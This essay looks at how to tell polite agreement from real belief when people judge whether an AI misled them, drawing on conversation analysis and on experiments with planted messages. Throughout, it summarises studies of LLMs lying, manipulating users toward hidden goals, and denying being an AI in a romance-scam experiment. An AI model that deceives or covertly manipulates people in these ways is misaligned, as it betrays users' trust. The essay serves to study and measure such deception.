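# Separating politeness from belief when people judge whether an AI deceived them

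## What these studies record and what they are taken to show

Much of what researchers know about deception by AI systems comes from studies in which people talk with a system and then answer questions about it. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The studies test whether the systems can pass for human, whether they mislead users and how far they shift opinions. Researchers cannot observe participants' beliefs directly, so their evidence is what participants type during the conversation or mark on a questionnaire afterwards.

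What people say can differ from what they think, because they let odd remarks pass, agree to keep a conversation going, avoid calling anyone a liar and dislike admitting that they were fooled. Four terms help separate the two. A *judge* is any participant whose response counts as evidence about the AI, even if nobody told them they were judging. The *partner* is the person or AI system the judge talks with. A judge's *belief* is what they privately think is true. The *verdict* is the answer the researchers record, such as a rating, a choice of "human" or "AI", or a report of having been deceived.

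### Three kinds of study

In some studies judges decide whether their partner is human, a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In a recent version, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the judge chats on a split screen with a person and an LLM, knowing that one of them is a machine, and picks the human after five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was given a persona to play. A forced choice doesn't show how sure the judge was, so some researchers also ask for confidence. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), judges tried to tell someone they knew from an impersonator, then rated their confidence on a slider, which displayed it as the probability that they had chosen correctly.

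Other studies ask judges whether an AI misled them. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which a player questions two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as the misuse of a festival's email account. One chatbot is allowed to lie, and the player "shuts off" the one they think is the liar. Over three days of public play in Italian, people completed 415 sessions and caught the liar in 56.6% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on how short, hedged and unhelpful the replies were did much better, at 75.6%. The verdicts alone do not show whether players missed those cues or noticed them and explained them away.

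The remaining studies measure opinions before and after a conversation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to rate statements such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests" from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed a related everyday question with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In some conditions, GPT-4o had instructions to steer the person towards a hidden goal. The researchers took the difference between the two ratings as the shift in belief.

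Studies commonly treat a difference between ratings as a change of mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines belief change as a change in "internal belief or preference" and computes it from ratings on the same 0–100 scale. A person who starts on one side of 50 and ends on the side the AI argued for counts as having flipped, so going from 48 to 52 is enough. The comparison group saw flip cards instead of talking to an AI. Comparing the two groups cancels out any politeness towards the researchers that both share, but not any politeness that comes from having had a conversation.

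Ratings are also the main measure in the wider literature on persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. Ten of its twelve effect sizes are based on measures of attitude, one on stated intentions and one on behaviour. In two of those ten, participants rated how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this measure may overstate persuasion because people give the socially desirable answer.

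GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the rates above may be out of date. But the inference from people's answers to their beliefs is the same whichever model a study uses.

### From a remark to a verdict

A person judging whether an AI deceived them first notices a problem or fails to, then forms a belief, shows or hides that belief in the conversation, and finally answers the researcher. In a hypothetical exchange, a user planning a trip to Paris asks a chatbot about the Eiffel Tower, and the chatbot says it opened in 1899 instead of 1889. The user types "oh, okay" and asks about tickets, which doesn't show whether they noticed the error or believed the date.

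Whether a user notices an AI's error depends on what they already know. If an AI says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, a user who has no idea when it opened has no reason to question the date. A user who vaguely remembers that Paris built it for a world's fair in 1889 will think the date sounds wrong.

A user who notices that a chatbot's answer conflicts with a dim memory may well conclude that the chatbot knows better. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which examines how people respond to manipulative behaviour by chatbots, reports this kind of deference. One participant, who rated their own knowledge of AI at the bottom of a five-point scale, said of a flattering claim, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right". Others found the behaviour strange but supposed that this was "probably just how the LLM works." A user can also stay undecided, leaning towards 1889 without much conviction,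 and a questionnaire that asks for a single year will not record that uncertainty.

The user who still thinks 1889 is right could write "1899?" or "wasn't it 1889?". Researchers who study conversation call such moves *repair*, the ways speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The user could also let it pass, which means noticing a problem and going on without raising it. One motive for silence is *face*, the public standing that a person claims in an interaction and that others usually help to protect. The user may also stay silent because they want tickets and do not care about the date.

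When this user types "oh, okay", the reply is a *false concession*, which means speaking or answering as if one believes something when one does not. A false concession need not be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets apart polite untruths, such as a servant's "Madam is not at home" to an unwelcome caller who understands what the phrase means. "Oh, okay" may likewise signal only that the user received the message. If so, a researcher who later reads the transcript and codes the reply as acceptance has mistaken politeness for belief.

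In the last step, the user answers the researcher. The user can again give the chatbot's answer without believing it, even though there is no obvious reason to be polite on a questionnaire. Writing 1889, which the user still believes, would show that the earlier "okay" was insincere, and the user may also suspect that the researcher is hoping for the chatbot's answer.

People can misreport what they experienced even when politeness plays no part. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a label saying that they were talking to an AI, and a control group saw none. When asked at the end, 150 of the 509 people in the control group (29.5%) reported having seen the label. Nearly all of them (98%) knew that they had talked with a chatbot, so they most likely inferred that the label must have been there and reported it as a memory. Nothing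 about the question was embarrassing, so a researcher who finds a gap between what people say and what they believe cannot attribute all of it to politeness.

### Asking before the truth comes out, or after

Deception is hard to ask about because people who still hold the false belief don't know they were deceived. A user who thinks the tower opened in 1899 will honestly answer "no" to "did the chatbot mislead you?" The question may also create the suspicion it is meant to measure. Researchers therefore ask either about the claim itself before the truth is revealed or about the experience afterwards.

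*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measures whether participants agree with an AI's claim. Participants answered questions, discussed them with an LLM "advisor", and gave an updated answer before learning which answer was correct. In the fifth and last conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's initial answer, so anyone who had started out right heard an argument for a wrong answer. The researchers counted the advisor as successful if the participant agreed with it at the end. This measure does not separate people the advisor convinced from people who gave way. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their ratings, which they collected before telling participants about the hidden goals. They say the shift may be a lasting revision or "transient compliance". To guard against the latter, they put distractor questions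 at the start and asked for written reflections at the end, but they did not test whether the new opinions lasted.

The clearest example of a study that questions participants afterwards is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on romance scams. Twenty-two people exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, a person and an LLM agent. The agent was built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Some participants had doubts. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a name, its excuse, "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", was accepted.

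In the exit survey, participants first rated how much they trusted each partner. A message then told them that one partner had been an AI and asked them which one. Twenty of the 22 answered correctly. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible reason is hindsight bias, meaning that once people knew an AI was present, they reinterpreted old oddities as signs of it. They may be right, but picking the more machine-like of two partners is also far easier than suspecting one of them unprompted, and some participants may have suspected a partner all week without saying so. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because the ratings before the message covered trust and connection, not whether a partner might be a machine.

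Participants rated the statement that they had been "convinced" the AI was human only after the researchers had identified it as an AI. By then they had also read that the study was about scams that had cost Americans over $4 billion, so agreeing meant counting themselves among the people such scams fool. A participant who had believed the partner was human and now disagreed would be making a *false denial*, answering as if they had not been deceived. Not everyone minds admitting they were deceived; the participant who had asked about AI wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

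The Eiffel Tower shows how the two timings go wrong. Each user below typed "oh, okay".

| What happened privately | Belief | "When did it open?", asked before any correction | "Did you believe 1899?", asked after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed nothing | 1899 | 1899 | Yes, or no (false denial) |
| Noticed, then trusted the chatbot | 1899 | 1899 | Yes, or no (false denial) |
| Noticed and kept to 1889 | 1889 | 1889, or 1899 (false concession) | No |

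The count of believers is too high before the correction because some people politely repeat a claim they never believed. It is too low afterwards because some believers are too embarrassed to admit they believed it. If 60 of 100 users write 1899 before the correction and 35 admit afterwards that they believed it, the true number is from 35 to 60, assuming nothing else affects the answers. Something else usually does, since people also honestly misremember what they used to think.

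Researchers can avoid part of the embarrassment by not asking people to admit they were fooled. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants read a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, rated its accuracy, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again, without having to say whether they had been fooled. They were also *overhearers*, people who judge a conversation without taking part in it, so they had no partner to be polite to. For the same reason, their answers may be a poor guide to what a user in the middle of a chat would believe or say.

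### False belief, felt deception and intent

A judge who is asked "did the AI deceive you?" could take the question to be about whether they came to hold a false belief, whether they felt deceived, or whether the AI intended to deceive them. Even an honest and accurate verdict answers only the question the judge had in mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so someone who misleads by accident has not deceived anybody. Someone can also intend to deceive without causing a false belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "a lie remains a lie if it is disbelieved". The chatbot's 1899 may have been a plain error, but the user who believed it still holds a false belief and may feel deceived on finding out.

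Researchers disagree about whether the definition of AI deception should include intent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by effects alone: a system deceives if its signals systematically produce false beliefs that change what people do in the system's favour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires that the system privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while it misleads. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a toy machine to explain why effects are not enough to show intent. The machine flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit to doing so. One time in four it trades and does not admit it. A user would be right to feel deceived, yet nothing in the machine chose the false report for its effect on anyone. Better evidence of intent would be that a model favours a false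 answer only when the falsehood benefits the model, and researchers have to look for that in the model because judges' verdicts cannot show it.

The wording of a manipulative message doesn't reliably show how far it changed someone's beliefs, either. Shen and colleagues ran existing automated tests for manipulation, persuasion and untruthfulness on their 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how far people's ratings had moved. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with the movement, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one (0.137). In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), human overhearers rated 60 generated dialogues for deceptiveness, and the automated measure that best matched their ratings was a computed estimate of how far the listener's beliefs had moved from the truth. This apparently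 contrary result relies on estimated beliefs, whereas Shen and colleagues had ratings from the people in the conversation.

People's sense of being deceived can change even when the AI's aim stays the same. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave 488 people advice from an LLM with a harmful hidden objective and showed some of them live warnings that named its tactics. The people who saw warnings rated the agent as less ethical and less well-intentioned, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards its goal. Some of that difference may come from people giving the answer the warnings invited. In earlier interviews, one person sensed that the agent was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the warning tags made this more apparent. Without the tags, that person might have had nothing definite to tell a researcher.

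## How conversation lets disbelief go unspoken

People say "oh, okay" to doubtful remarks from friends, colleagues and waiters as well as chatbots. Researchers who study everyday talk know a good deal about when listeners challenge a remark and when they let it pass. Almost all the evidence comes from people talking with people, so applying it to conversations with an AI is mostly extrapolation.

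Goodwin and Heritage (1990), in *Conversation Analysis*, describe talk as the means by which people reach a shared understanding and coordinate what they do. Conversation analysts record conversations that would have taken place anyway and transcribe them in fine detail, down to cut-off words and silences measured in tenths of a second. They then collect many instances of the same move and look for what they have in common. To find out how a listener took a remark, they look at what the listener says next. *Concurrent Operations on Talk* (1987) examines how people evaluate things together and how they "achieve, and display to each other" a matching understanding of events. Such a display can be a false concession, so conversation analysis can explain what "okay" does in a conversation, but not what the person who said it believed.

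### Why listeners rarely correct speakers

The standard account of repair is Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks's 1977 paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They noticed that the person who starts a repair is often not the person who completes it. Either the speaker of the troublesome words or a listener can start the repair, and either can complete it, which gives four combinations. The examples come from their transcripts, with the spelling tidied.

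| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | Someone says "this year", then "I mean this quarter". |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?" and Dan replies "Well he was." |
| Speaker | Listener | Someone can't think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts". |
| Listener | Listener | Someone says that a group was "just playing around", and the listener puts in "fooling around". |

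Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, partly because the speaker gets the first chance to fix a problem. Speakers can correct themselves mid-sentence or in the short gap after they finish. Listeners seldom interrupt to start a repair, and they often wait slightly longer than usual before speaking, which gives the speaker more time. If the listener then doesn't challenge the remark, the speaker can still fix the problem in their next turn. Nearly all repairs start within these three turns, so a remark that nobody questions straight away will probably never be questioned.

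Even when listeners speak up, they tend to point out the problem and leave the speaker to correct it. When Ken mentioned a "waiter", Al said "Waiter?" Ken changed it to "Waitress, sorry", and Al said "That's better", so Al had evidently known the right word. Listeners who offer a correction usually hedge it ("Quail, I think"), phrase it as a question ("You mean narrow?") or make a joke of it. Blunt corrections mostly come in reply to these hedged suggestions, as when the man who heard "Quail, I think" answered "No that's not quail, that's a pigeon."

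Schegloff and colleagues argue that listeners rarely correct speakers because a correction delays the conversation unnecessarily and speakers tend to hear it as disagreement. A listener who understood a remark well enough to correct it also understood it well enough to reply, and a reply is expected next. Schegloff and colleagues accept the odd consequence that the surer a listener is of a correction, the less reason there is to make it. A user who is certain that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 can understand a chatbot that says 1899, completely disbelieve it, and go straight on to asking about tickets without mentioning the error.

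In conversation analysis, "preference" describes how people time and phrase their responses. Schegloff and colleagues say explicitly that it does not refer to motives, so their findings don't show that people hold back out of kindness. They also give no percentages for the four combinations. They mention an apparent exception, based on casual observation and a small amount of recorded talk: adults correct children fairly freely, and may do the same with anyone who is still learning. If users see a chatbot as a learner, their silence is better evidence that they believe it than silence toward a competent adult would be.

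People are much less reluctant to ask for clarification. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) looked for repairs started by a listener in 48.5 hours of conversation across 12 languages, from Mandarin to Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, 92% of the cases in each language fell into three types: an open request such as "huh?", a narrower one such as "who?", or a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "she had a boy?" People generally chose the most specific type they could. Noise during the original remark raised the estimated chance of an open request from 39% to 78%, as expected if the listener had missed the words.

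That rate counts only the problems that somebody raised, not those that went unmentioned. The recordings were also of families and friends, who may ask "huh?" more readily than a stranger in an experiment would. And "huh?" doesn't always signal a real problem. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, found that a substantial proportion of 227 collected cases served some other purpose, such as joking.

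Evidence about AI partners is thinner. *The conversational action test* (Albert, Housley and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary service calls with calls made by Google Duplex, a booking system from 2018 that Google has since withdrawn. It had only five complete Duplex calls and some fragments, all published and seemingly edited by Google. The paper argues that repair is a natural test of mutual understanding, since either party can use it at any moment. It also cites a study by Pütz and Esposito of LLM-based chatbots, in which the humans did most of the repair. If that still holds for current systems, a misunderstanding with a chatbot will usually last until the user decides to mention it.

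### How people disagree without saying no

Suppose two friends have just finished a guided tour. One says "She was brilliant", and after 0.8 seconds of silence the other replies "Well, she knew a lot of dates, yeah." Most English speakers would hear that the second friend did not think much of the guide, even though the reply contains no "no" and ends in "yeah". The answer comes late, "well" signals that it will not be straightforward, and the second friend agrees to less than the first one claimed. A friend who agreed would probably have said "Oh, she was fantastic" without a pause.

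The preference for agreement means that people agree quickly and plainly, but delay, soften or explain their disagreement. The idea goes back to Sacks (1987), in *On the Preferences for Agreement and Contiguity in Sequences in Conversation*, and to Anita Pomerantz's 1984 work on how people respond to each other's opinions. Schegloff points out in *Getting serious* that people often disagree without saying "no", and that when they do say it, a silence or other words may come first.

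Agreement is usually the preferred response, but according to *Preference* (Pomerantz and Heritage, 2012), disagreement is preferred when speakers criticise themselves, and a compliment puts its recipient under several pressures at once. If someone says "I'm hopeless with names", the expected answer is some form of "no, you're not". In the romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a participant who accepted the agent's "so forgetful" excuse may have believed it, or may just have offered the reassurance people usually give when someone apologises for themselves.

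The manner of a response can also conflict with its content. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for the field, gives the example of a person who sounds reluctant because they pause before accepting an invitation. A researcher who codes only the words will record an acceptance. Measuring the delay may not solve the problem, because a person can be slow for other reasons. When Kendrick and Torreira (2015) studied the question, nobody had verified that timing alone could separate welcome answers from unwelcome ones.

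Timing is even harder to interpret in a typed chat. A user who takes ten seconds to answer may be hesitating, reading or looking at another window, and the chatbot usually receives only the finished message. "Well, I suppose so, yeah" still looks doubtful in writing, but when a user hesitates and then types "yeah", the transcript looks the same as if they had readily agreed.

### Doubt that sounds like mishearing

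A listener who finds a remark hard to believe can ask to hear it again. Svennevig (2008), in *Trying the easiest solution first in other-initiation of repair*, found that people prefer to treat a problem as the least serious kind it could be. They often respond to something unacceptable as if they had not heard it, and raise their objection only if that fails. Factual errors are among these problems, since Gisladottir (2015), following Svennevig, counts saying something incorrect as a trouble that listeners use repair to deal with.

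Speakers sometimes recognize that a request to repeat something isn't really about hearing. In a phone call that Schegloff and colleagues transcribed, one person mentions having wanted to invite the other over to "talk", and the other replies, "you mean get drunk don't you". When the first person asks "What?", the other defends the accusation by saying "It's Saturday", rather than repeating it as they would have if they had taken the question as a hearing problem. Svennevig also reports people answering an apparent hearing problem by explaining or modifying what they said.

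The indirect approach lets both sides avoid an open dispute, but it makes the doubt hard to identify later. A user who types "1899?" may want the date confirmed, may not see why it matters, or may think it is wrong. A chatbot that replies "Yes, 1899" addresses only the first possibility. The user must then disagree openly or drop the matter, and "oh, okay" is the easy way to drop it. "Sorry?" might be a clearer sign of doubt in a chat window than on the telephone, because nobody mishears a typed message, but this is a guess, since Svennevig's findings concern spoken conversation.

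### Letting it pass

*We're running out of fuel* proposes that whether people repair a misunderstanding depends on whether they are aware of it, how much it matters to them and how hard it would be to fix. The title quotes the first officer of Avianca Flight 52, who told air traffic control in New York on January 25, 1990, "We're running out of fuel." The controller answered "Okay." The crew had not used the standard words for an emergency, so the controller did not realise that they were in one. The crew did not realise that the controller had misunderstood, so neither side corrected it, and the plane crashed on Long Island.

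Unlike the controller, the customer in another of the paper's examples, adapted from an anecdote by the psychologist Herbert Clark, knew there was a mistake. He ordered English breakfast tea, the server checked "That was Earl Grey?", and he said "Right." Perhaps he didn't care which tea he got, or thought a correction wasn't worth the trouble or embarrassment. He may even have decided he would rather have Earl Grey, in which case his "Right" was sincere about what he now wanted but false about what he had ordered. In a transcript, his response looks much like the controller's, since both accept the error with a short word and don't correct it. To tell whether someone missed an error or let it pass, researchers need other evidence, such as experiments in which they plant incoherent remarks and later check who noticed them.

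Letting things pass is often sensible. *The discursive accomplishment of normality* (Firth, 1996) studied non-native English speakers who were managers doing business with each other in English. Their English was sometimes very odd, but they worked to make the conversation look orderly and normal anyway. Listeners can ignore a strange word, assuming it will become clear later or won't matter. Chatbot users may do something similar when they attribute strange behaviour to how the technology works, as some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* did.

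### Two meanings of accommodation

Letting a remark pass can also change what is taken for granted in a conversation. The philosopher David Lewis described this in 1979 and called it accommodation. Speakers often presuppose something without asserting it, and if nobody objects, the conversation continues as though everyone had already agreed to it. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Because the tower opened after the 1889 world's fair had closed, visitors to the fair never saw it," and the user replies, "what a shame". The user has responded to the part about the visitors and, by not objecting, has let the false claim about when the tower opened stand as a shared assumption.

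Objecting here would take more effort than objecting to a plain statement of the date. "No, that's not true" sounds like a denial that the visitors missed the tower, so the user has to stop and question the assumption directly, as in "Hang on, didn't it open for the fair?" A person can also go along with an assumption for the sake of the conversation and drop it when the conversation ends. Lewis's account concerns what the participants treat as settled between them, which may differ from what they privately believe.

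In social psychology, accommodation usually means that people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to, an idea Howard Giles developed from the 1970s onwards. Speakers may move towards a partner's accent, pace or choice of words, or away from them to mark a difference. A user may start calling the Eiffel Tower "the Iron Lady" after a chatbot does so, perhaps out of friendliness or because the phrase is handy. This is weak evidence that the user believes the chatbot's facts.

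Shared wording can even be a sign of doubt. Dingemanse and colleagues found that 48.3% of the listeners' attempts to start a repair repeated some or all of the problematic remark. A user who replies "1899?", for example, repeats the chatbot's date to question it. A program that scored agreement by counting shared words would count this doubt as agreement, which is a problem for any attempt to use accommodation as a measure of belief.

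### What common responses reveal

The shortest responses are the easiest to overinterpret. *Between and Within* (1986) distinguishes sounds such as "uh huh" from assessments such as "oh wow". A listener who says "uh huh" passes up the chance to start a repair and lets the speaker continue, while one who says "oh wow" treats what the speaker said as remarkable. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' transcripts, Hannah says that a man is going to make his own "paintings", and Bea says "Mm hm". Hannah then corrects "paintings" to "frames", and Bea says "Yeah". Bea's "mm hm" may have meant that she believed the first version, or only that she was listening.

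"Yeah" can be just as noncommittal. In a call transcribed by Jefferson (2002), Lottie explains that she didn't phone because she thought some people might still be there, and Emma says "Yah". Emma acknowledges the reason but has no way to check what Lottie was thinking.

Apparent disbelief is also an unreliable sign of what someone believes. *Recognizing Assessable Names* (2003) analyses a conversation in which Mike describes some Cords, a make of classic car, and Curt suggests that they are "not original". This lets Mike insist that they are very original, and the two end up admiring the cars together. "Really?" can likewise invite the speaker to say more.

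Changes of topic are hard even to locate. According to *The Organization of Sequences as a Source of Coherence in Talk-in-Interaction*, people often shift the subject gradually, and it can be difficult to say what a single sentence is about. A user who moves from the tower's opening date to its opening hours may be avoiding an argument or planning the trip.

The table applies these findings to a judge's responses to an AI. Its entries are cautious interpretations of each response, not estimates of how often each meaning occurs with current systems.

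| Response | What it does in talk | What it suggests about the judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mm" | Lets the partner continue and passes up a chance to start a repair | The judge is following, or wants to appear to be | Whether the judge believed or even understood the remark |
| "Right" | Confirms or accepts the remark so that the conversation can move on | The judge is willing to proceed on that basis | Whether the judge thinks it is true, as with the customer's tea |
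| "Really?" | Invites the partner to confirm, explain or say more | The judge treats the remark as surprising or interesting, or wants to seem to | Whether the judge doubts it, and whether the partner's answer removes the doubt |
| Silence | In speech, gives the partner time to fix a problem and often comes before disagreement | In speech, possible trouble; in a typed chat, very little | Whether the judge is doubtful, thinking, distracted or busy typing |
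| Topic change | Leaves the remark unchallenged | The judge has not chosen to pursue the point | Whether the judge believed it, missed it, disbelieved it or did not care |

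## Not noticing, believing and noticing but staying silent

A user who replies "oh, okay" when a chatbot gives the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower may have missed the error, noticed it but trusted the chatbot, or disbelieved the date without saying so. According to *We're running out of fuel*, conversation analysts take the absence of repair as evidence that people understood each other well enough to go on.

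To study listeners who stay silent, several experimenters have planted problems in conversations and then asked people whether they noticed. None of the research in this section involved an LLM. Almost all of it looked at conversations between people, and the one machine, Lenny, is a set of recordings, so applying the results to current chatbots is extrapolation.

### Crossed conversations

Before running the experiment in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) asked 20 students and professors to imagine a person who is chatting with one partner and suddenly starts talking as if to another. All 20 expected the partner to notice.

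The researchers then created this situation in the laboratory. Forty students chatted in pairs by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Half of the pairs looked for differences in how their two copies were coloured, and the rest discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with. Without their knowledge, another pair was chatting at the same time about a cartoon of different people. The software swapped partners between the two pairs four times, for 30 seconds each time. Every incoming message still appeared in red after the word "Partner:".

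When the chat ended, participants answered general questions on the screen, such as whether the conversation had gone smoothly and whether they had noticed anything unusual. Finally, they read that half of all participants had received some messages meant for somebody else, and they could earn $3 by correctly answering which half they were in. Galantucci and Roberts dropped six people whose answers contradicted each other. Of the rest, 8 of 19 in the colour task (42%) and 5 of 15 in the discussion task (33%) said that their conversation had not been crossed with another. The lowest figure was 27%, among the 11 people in the discussion task whose chats contained an unmistakable sign of the crossing.

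Four overhearers, who read the transcripts knowing that some were crossed, did much better. They misclassified only 1 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the colour task and 4 of the 20 from the discussions. They had unlimited time and were paid double for a perfect score. A researcher reading a chat log is in a similar position, and may wrongly assume that a participant noticed an obvious error and politely ignored it.

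People also report problems that never happened. Galantucci and Roberts repeated the experiment with 20 new participants and no crossings, and six (30%) said their chats had been crossed. Some of the correct answers in the main experiment were therefore probably guesses. Before any exclusions, 26 of the 40 people in crossed chats said "crossed". That total would result if 20 of them noticed and 30% of the other 20 guessed "crossed", so perhaps only half noticed. The estimate is rough because the comparison group was small, and it assumes that everyone who noticed said so.

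### Planted messages

The crossings varied a lot in how strange they looked, so the same laboratory next wrote the strange messages itself. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, had 80 students work in pairs to discuss photographs of six famous people, and replaced one message from each partner with a fake. For 40 of the students, the fake mentioned someone who was not in the photographs, as in "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". For the other 40, the fake mentioned a celebrity who was in the photographs but got the sender's gender wrong, so a man the participant had met minutes earlier seemed to write "women like me".

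The final question again offered $3 for a correct answer. Sixteen people in the first group and 11 in the second said they had had a normal conversation, a total of 27 out of 80 (34%). Roberts and colleagues also give a figure of 38%, which leaves out 12 people whose answers they considered unreliable.

This time the researchers checked for guessing by telling everyone that there had been a fake message, showing them the transcript and asking them to find it. Of the 53 people who had said their chat contained a fake, 42 picked a line within three lines of the fake message or of a partner's reaction to it. The other 11 had probably guessed. One participant had answered correctly only because he found it odd that his partner mentioned watching the film *Inglourious Basterds*. So 42 of 80 people, again about half, both reported a fake message and could point to it.

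The check is less informative about the people who had reported a normal conversation. One of them skipped it by mistake, and 12 of the remaining 26 found the line. Those 12 may have noticed the message during the chat and kept quiet, or they may have first spotted it in the transcript, as an overhearer would. The 14 who could not find it even after being told it was there are much better evidence that people really miss such messages.

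Participants could also notice a strange message without concluding that somebody else wrote it. Someone who took the remark about Oprah for a joke could honestly say that the conversation was normal. That person should still have mentioned the remark when asked about anything unusual, but only one of the 27 did. Either few people noticed it and explained it away, or those who did kept quiet about it on the questionnaire too.

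### Nonsense spoken aloud

Written chat may hide cues that people would pick up in person. *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) reports a study in which 30 people each talked face to face with a confederate, someone secretly working for the researchers. They ranked questions such as whether they would rather live in a tree or in a cave. At least eight minutes in, while the participant was silent, the confederate clearly said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a famous example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. A minute later, an experimenter stopped the conversation and took the two to separate rooms.

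Ten of the 30 participants said they had heard a nonsensical sentence, but only one of them picked it out of a list with 20 other nonsensical sentences. The other 20 participants said they had heard no such sentence, and their confidence in that answer averaged 8.8 on a ten-point scale.

The table gives the answers to the final question in all of these experiments, before any exclusions.

| Experiment | Participants | Said that nothing had been altered or planted |
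|---|---|---|
| Crossed chats, colour differences | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Crossed chats, discussion | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Fake message, celebrity not in the photographs | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Fake message, wrong gender | 40 | 11 (28%) |
| Nonsense sentence, face to face | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Ordinary chats, nothing altered | 20 | 14 (70%) |

The last two rows are almost the same, so most of the ten "yes" answers in the face-to-face study could have been guesses. The comparison is loose, because the ordinary chats were typed and the face-to-face study had no control group of its own. Roberts and colleagues think instead that the nine noticed the sentence and forgot it within minutes, because meaningless sentences are hard to remember.

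If they are right, forgetting is a problem for all these experiments. Someone who notices an odd remark, lets it pass and forgets it will give the same answer at the end as someone who never noticed. In the crossed chats, up to 12 minutes could go by between a crossing and the questions. The title of the published article on the face-to-face study, *Content deafness* (Roberts, Galantucci and Langstein, 2018), suggests that people didn't notice, but the design can't rule out forgetting. Showing the list of sentences to all 30 participants would have helped, because anyone who denied hearing nonsense and then picked the right sentence would at least have heard it.

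### Could politeness have hidden noticing?

Politeness towards the partner could easily explain why someone didn't object during a conversation, but it is harder to see why it would affect answers to the final question. Participants answered it on a screen or in a separate room, they could tell from the question that many people had received a planted message, and they earned money for a correct answer. In the chats, a person who said "crossed" or "inserted" was also excusing the partner, because either answer implied that somebody else had written the strange message. And in the ordinary chats, people erred in the other direction, towards suspecting a trick, as participants in psychology experiments often do. This tendency also complicates suspicion probes.

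Politeness could more easily have affected answers to the earlier questions. People asked "Did the conversation go smoothly?" can easily give a kind answer about a partner who has done nothing wrong. In the crossed chats, five people said everything had gone well and then said their chat had been crossed. Galantucci and Roberts treated them as guessers, but people who had noticed and kept quiet out of courtesy would have answered the same way. Putting all six excluded participants back hardly changes the result, raising the share who said "crossed" from 62% to 65%.

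I would be more confident in my reading of politeness here if the researchers had varied the payment or told some participants that their answers would be anonymous.

It would also help to know how many participants questioned the strange message during the chat, because that would show how often people who notice a problem speak up.

### When the task depends on being understood

In most of these conversations, little depended on any single message. Micklos, Walker and Fay (2020), in *Are People Sensitive to Problems in Communication?*, gave 44 pairs a task in which every description mattered. Over 72 rounds of text chat, partners took turns describing an abstract shape for the other to identify. Identifiers were less confident in the rounds they got wrong. Describers were less confident in rounds where someone started a repair, and those rounds failed more often. Micklos and colleagues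 conclude that people are sensitive to communication problems to some degree and use repair where they need it.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Average confidence can drop even when many misunderstandings go unnoticed, and the misunderstandings in this task arose naturally, whereas the fake messages came from outside the conversation. The need for accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because finding colour differences also requires accurate information, yet slightly more people missed the crossings in that task than in the open discussion. It may matter more that each round of the shape task depended on one particular description. If so, a user who asks a chatbot which visa to apply for should notice more errors than one chatting to pass the time, though neither experiment tested that.

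Confidence can also be far too high overall and still fall when something goes wrong. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Americans who knew no Chinese listened to Mandarin speakers and greatly overestimated how well they understood the speakers' intentions. Listeners that confident have little reason to ask for clarification.

### Random answers heard as advice

People can also notice something odd and make sense of it. Roberts and colleagues reproduce an exchange from the crossed chats in which a student received "she looks like a singer" from a stranger in the other pair and asked, "who looks like a singer?" The question reached her real partner, who had not mentioned a singer. The partner answered that Cleopatra seemed to have a makeshift microphone in her hand, and the conversation made sense again.

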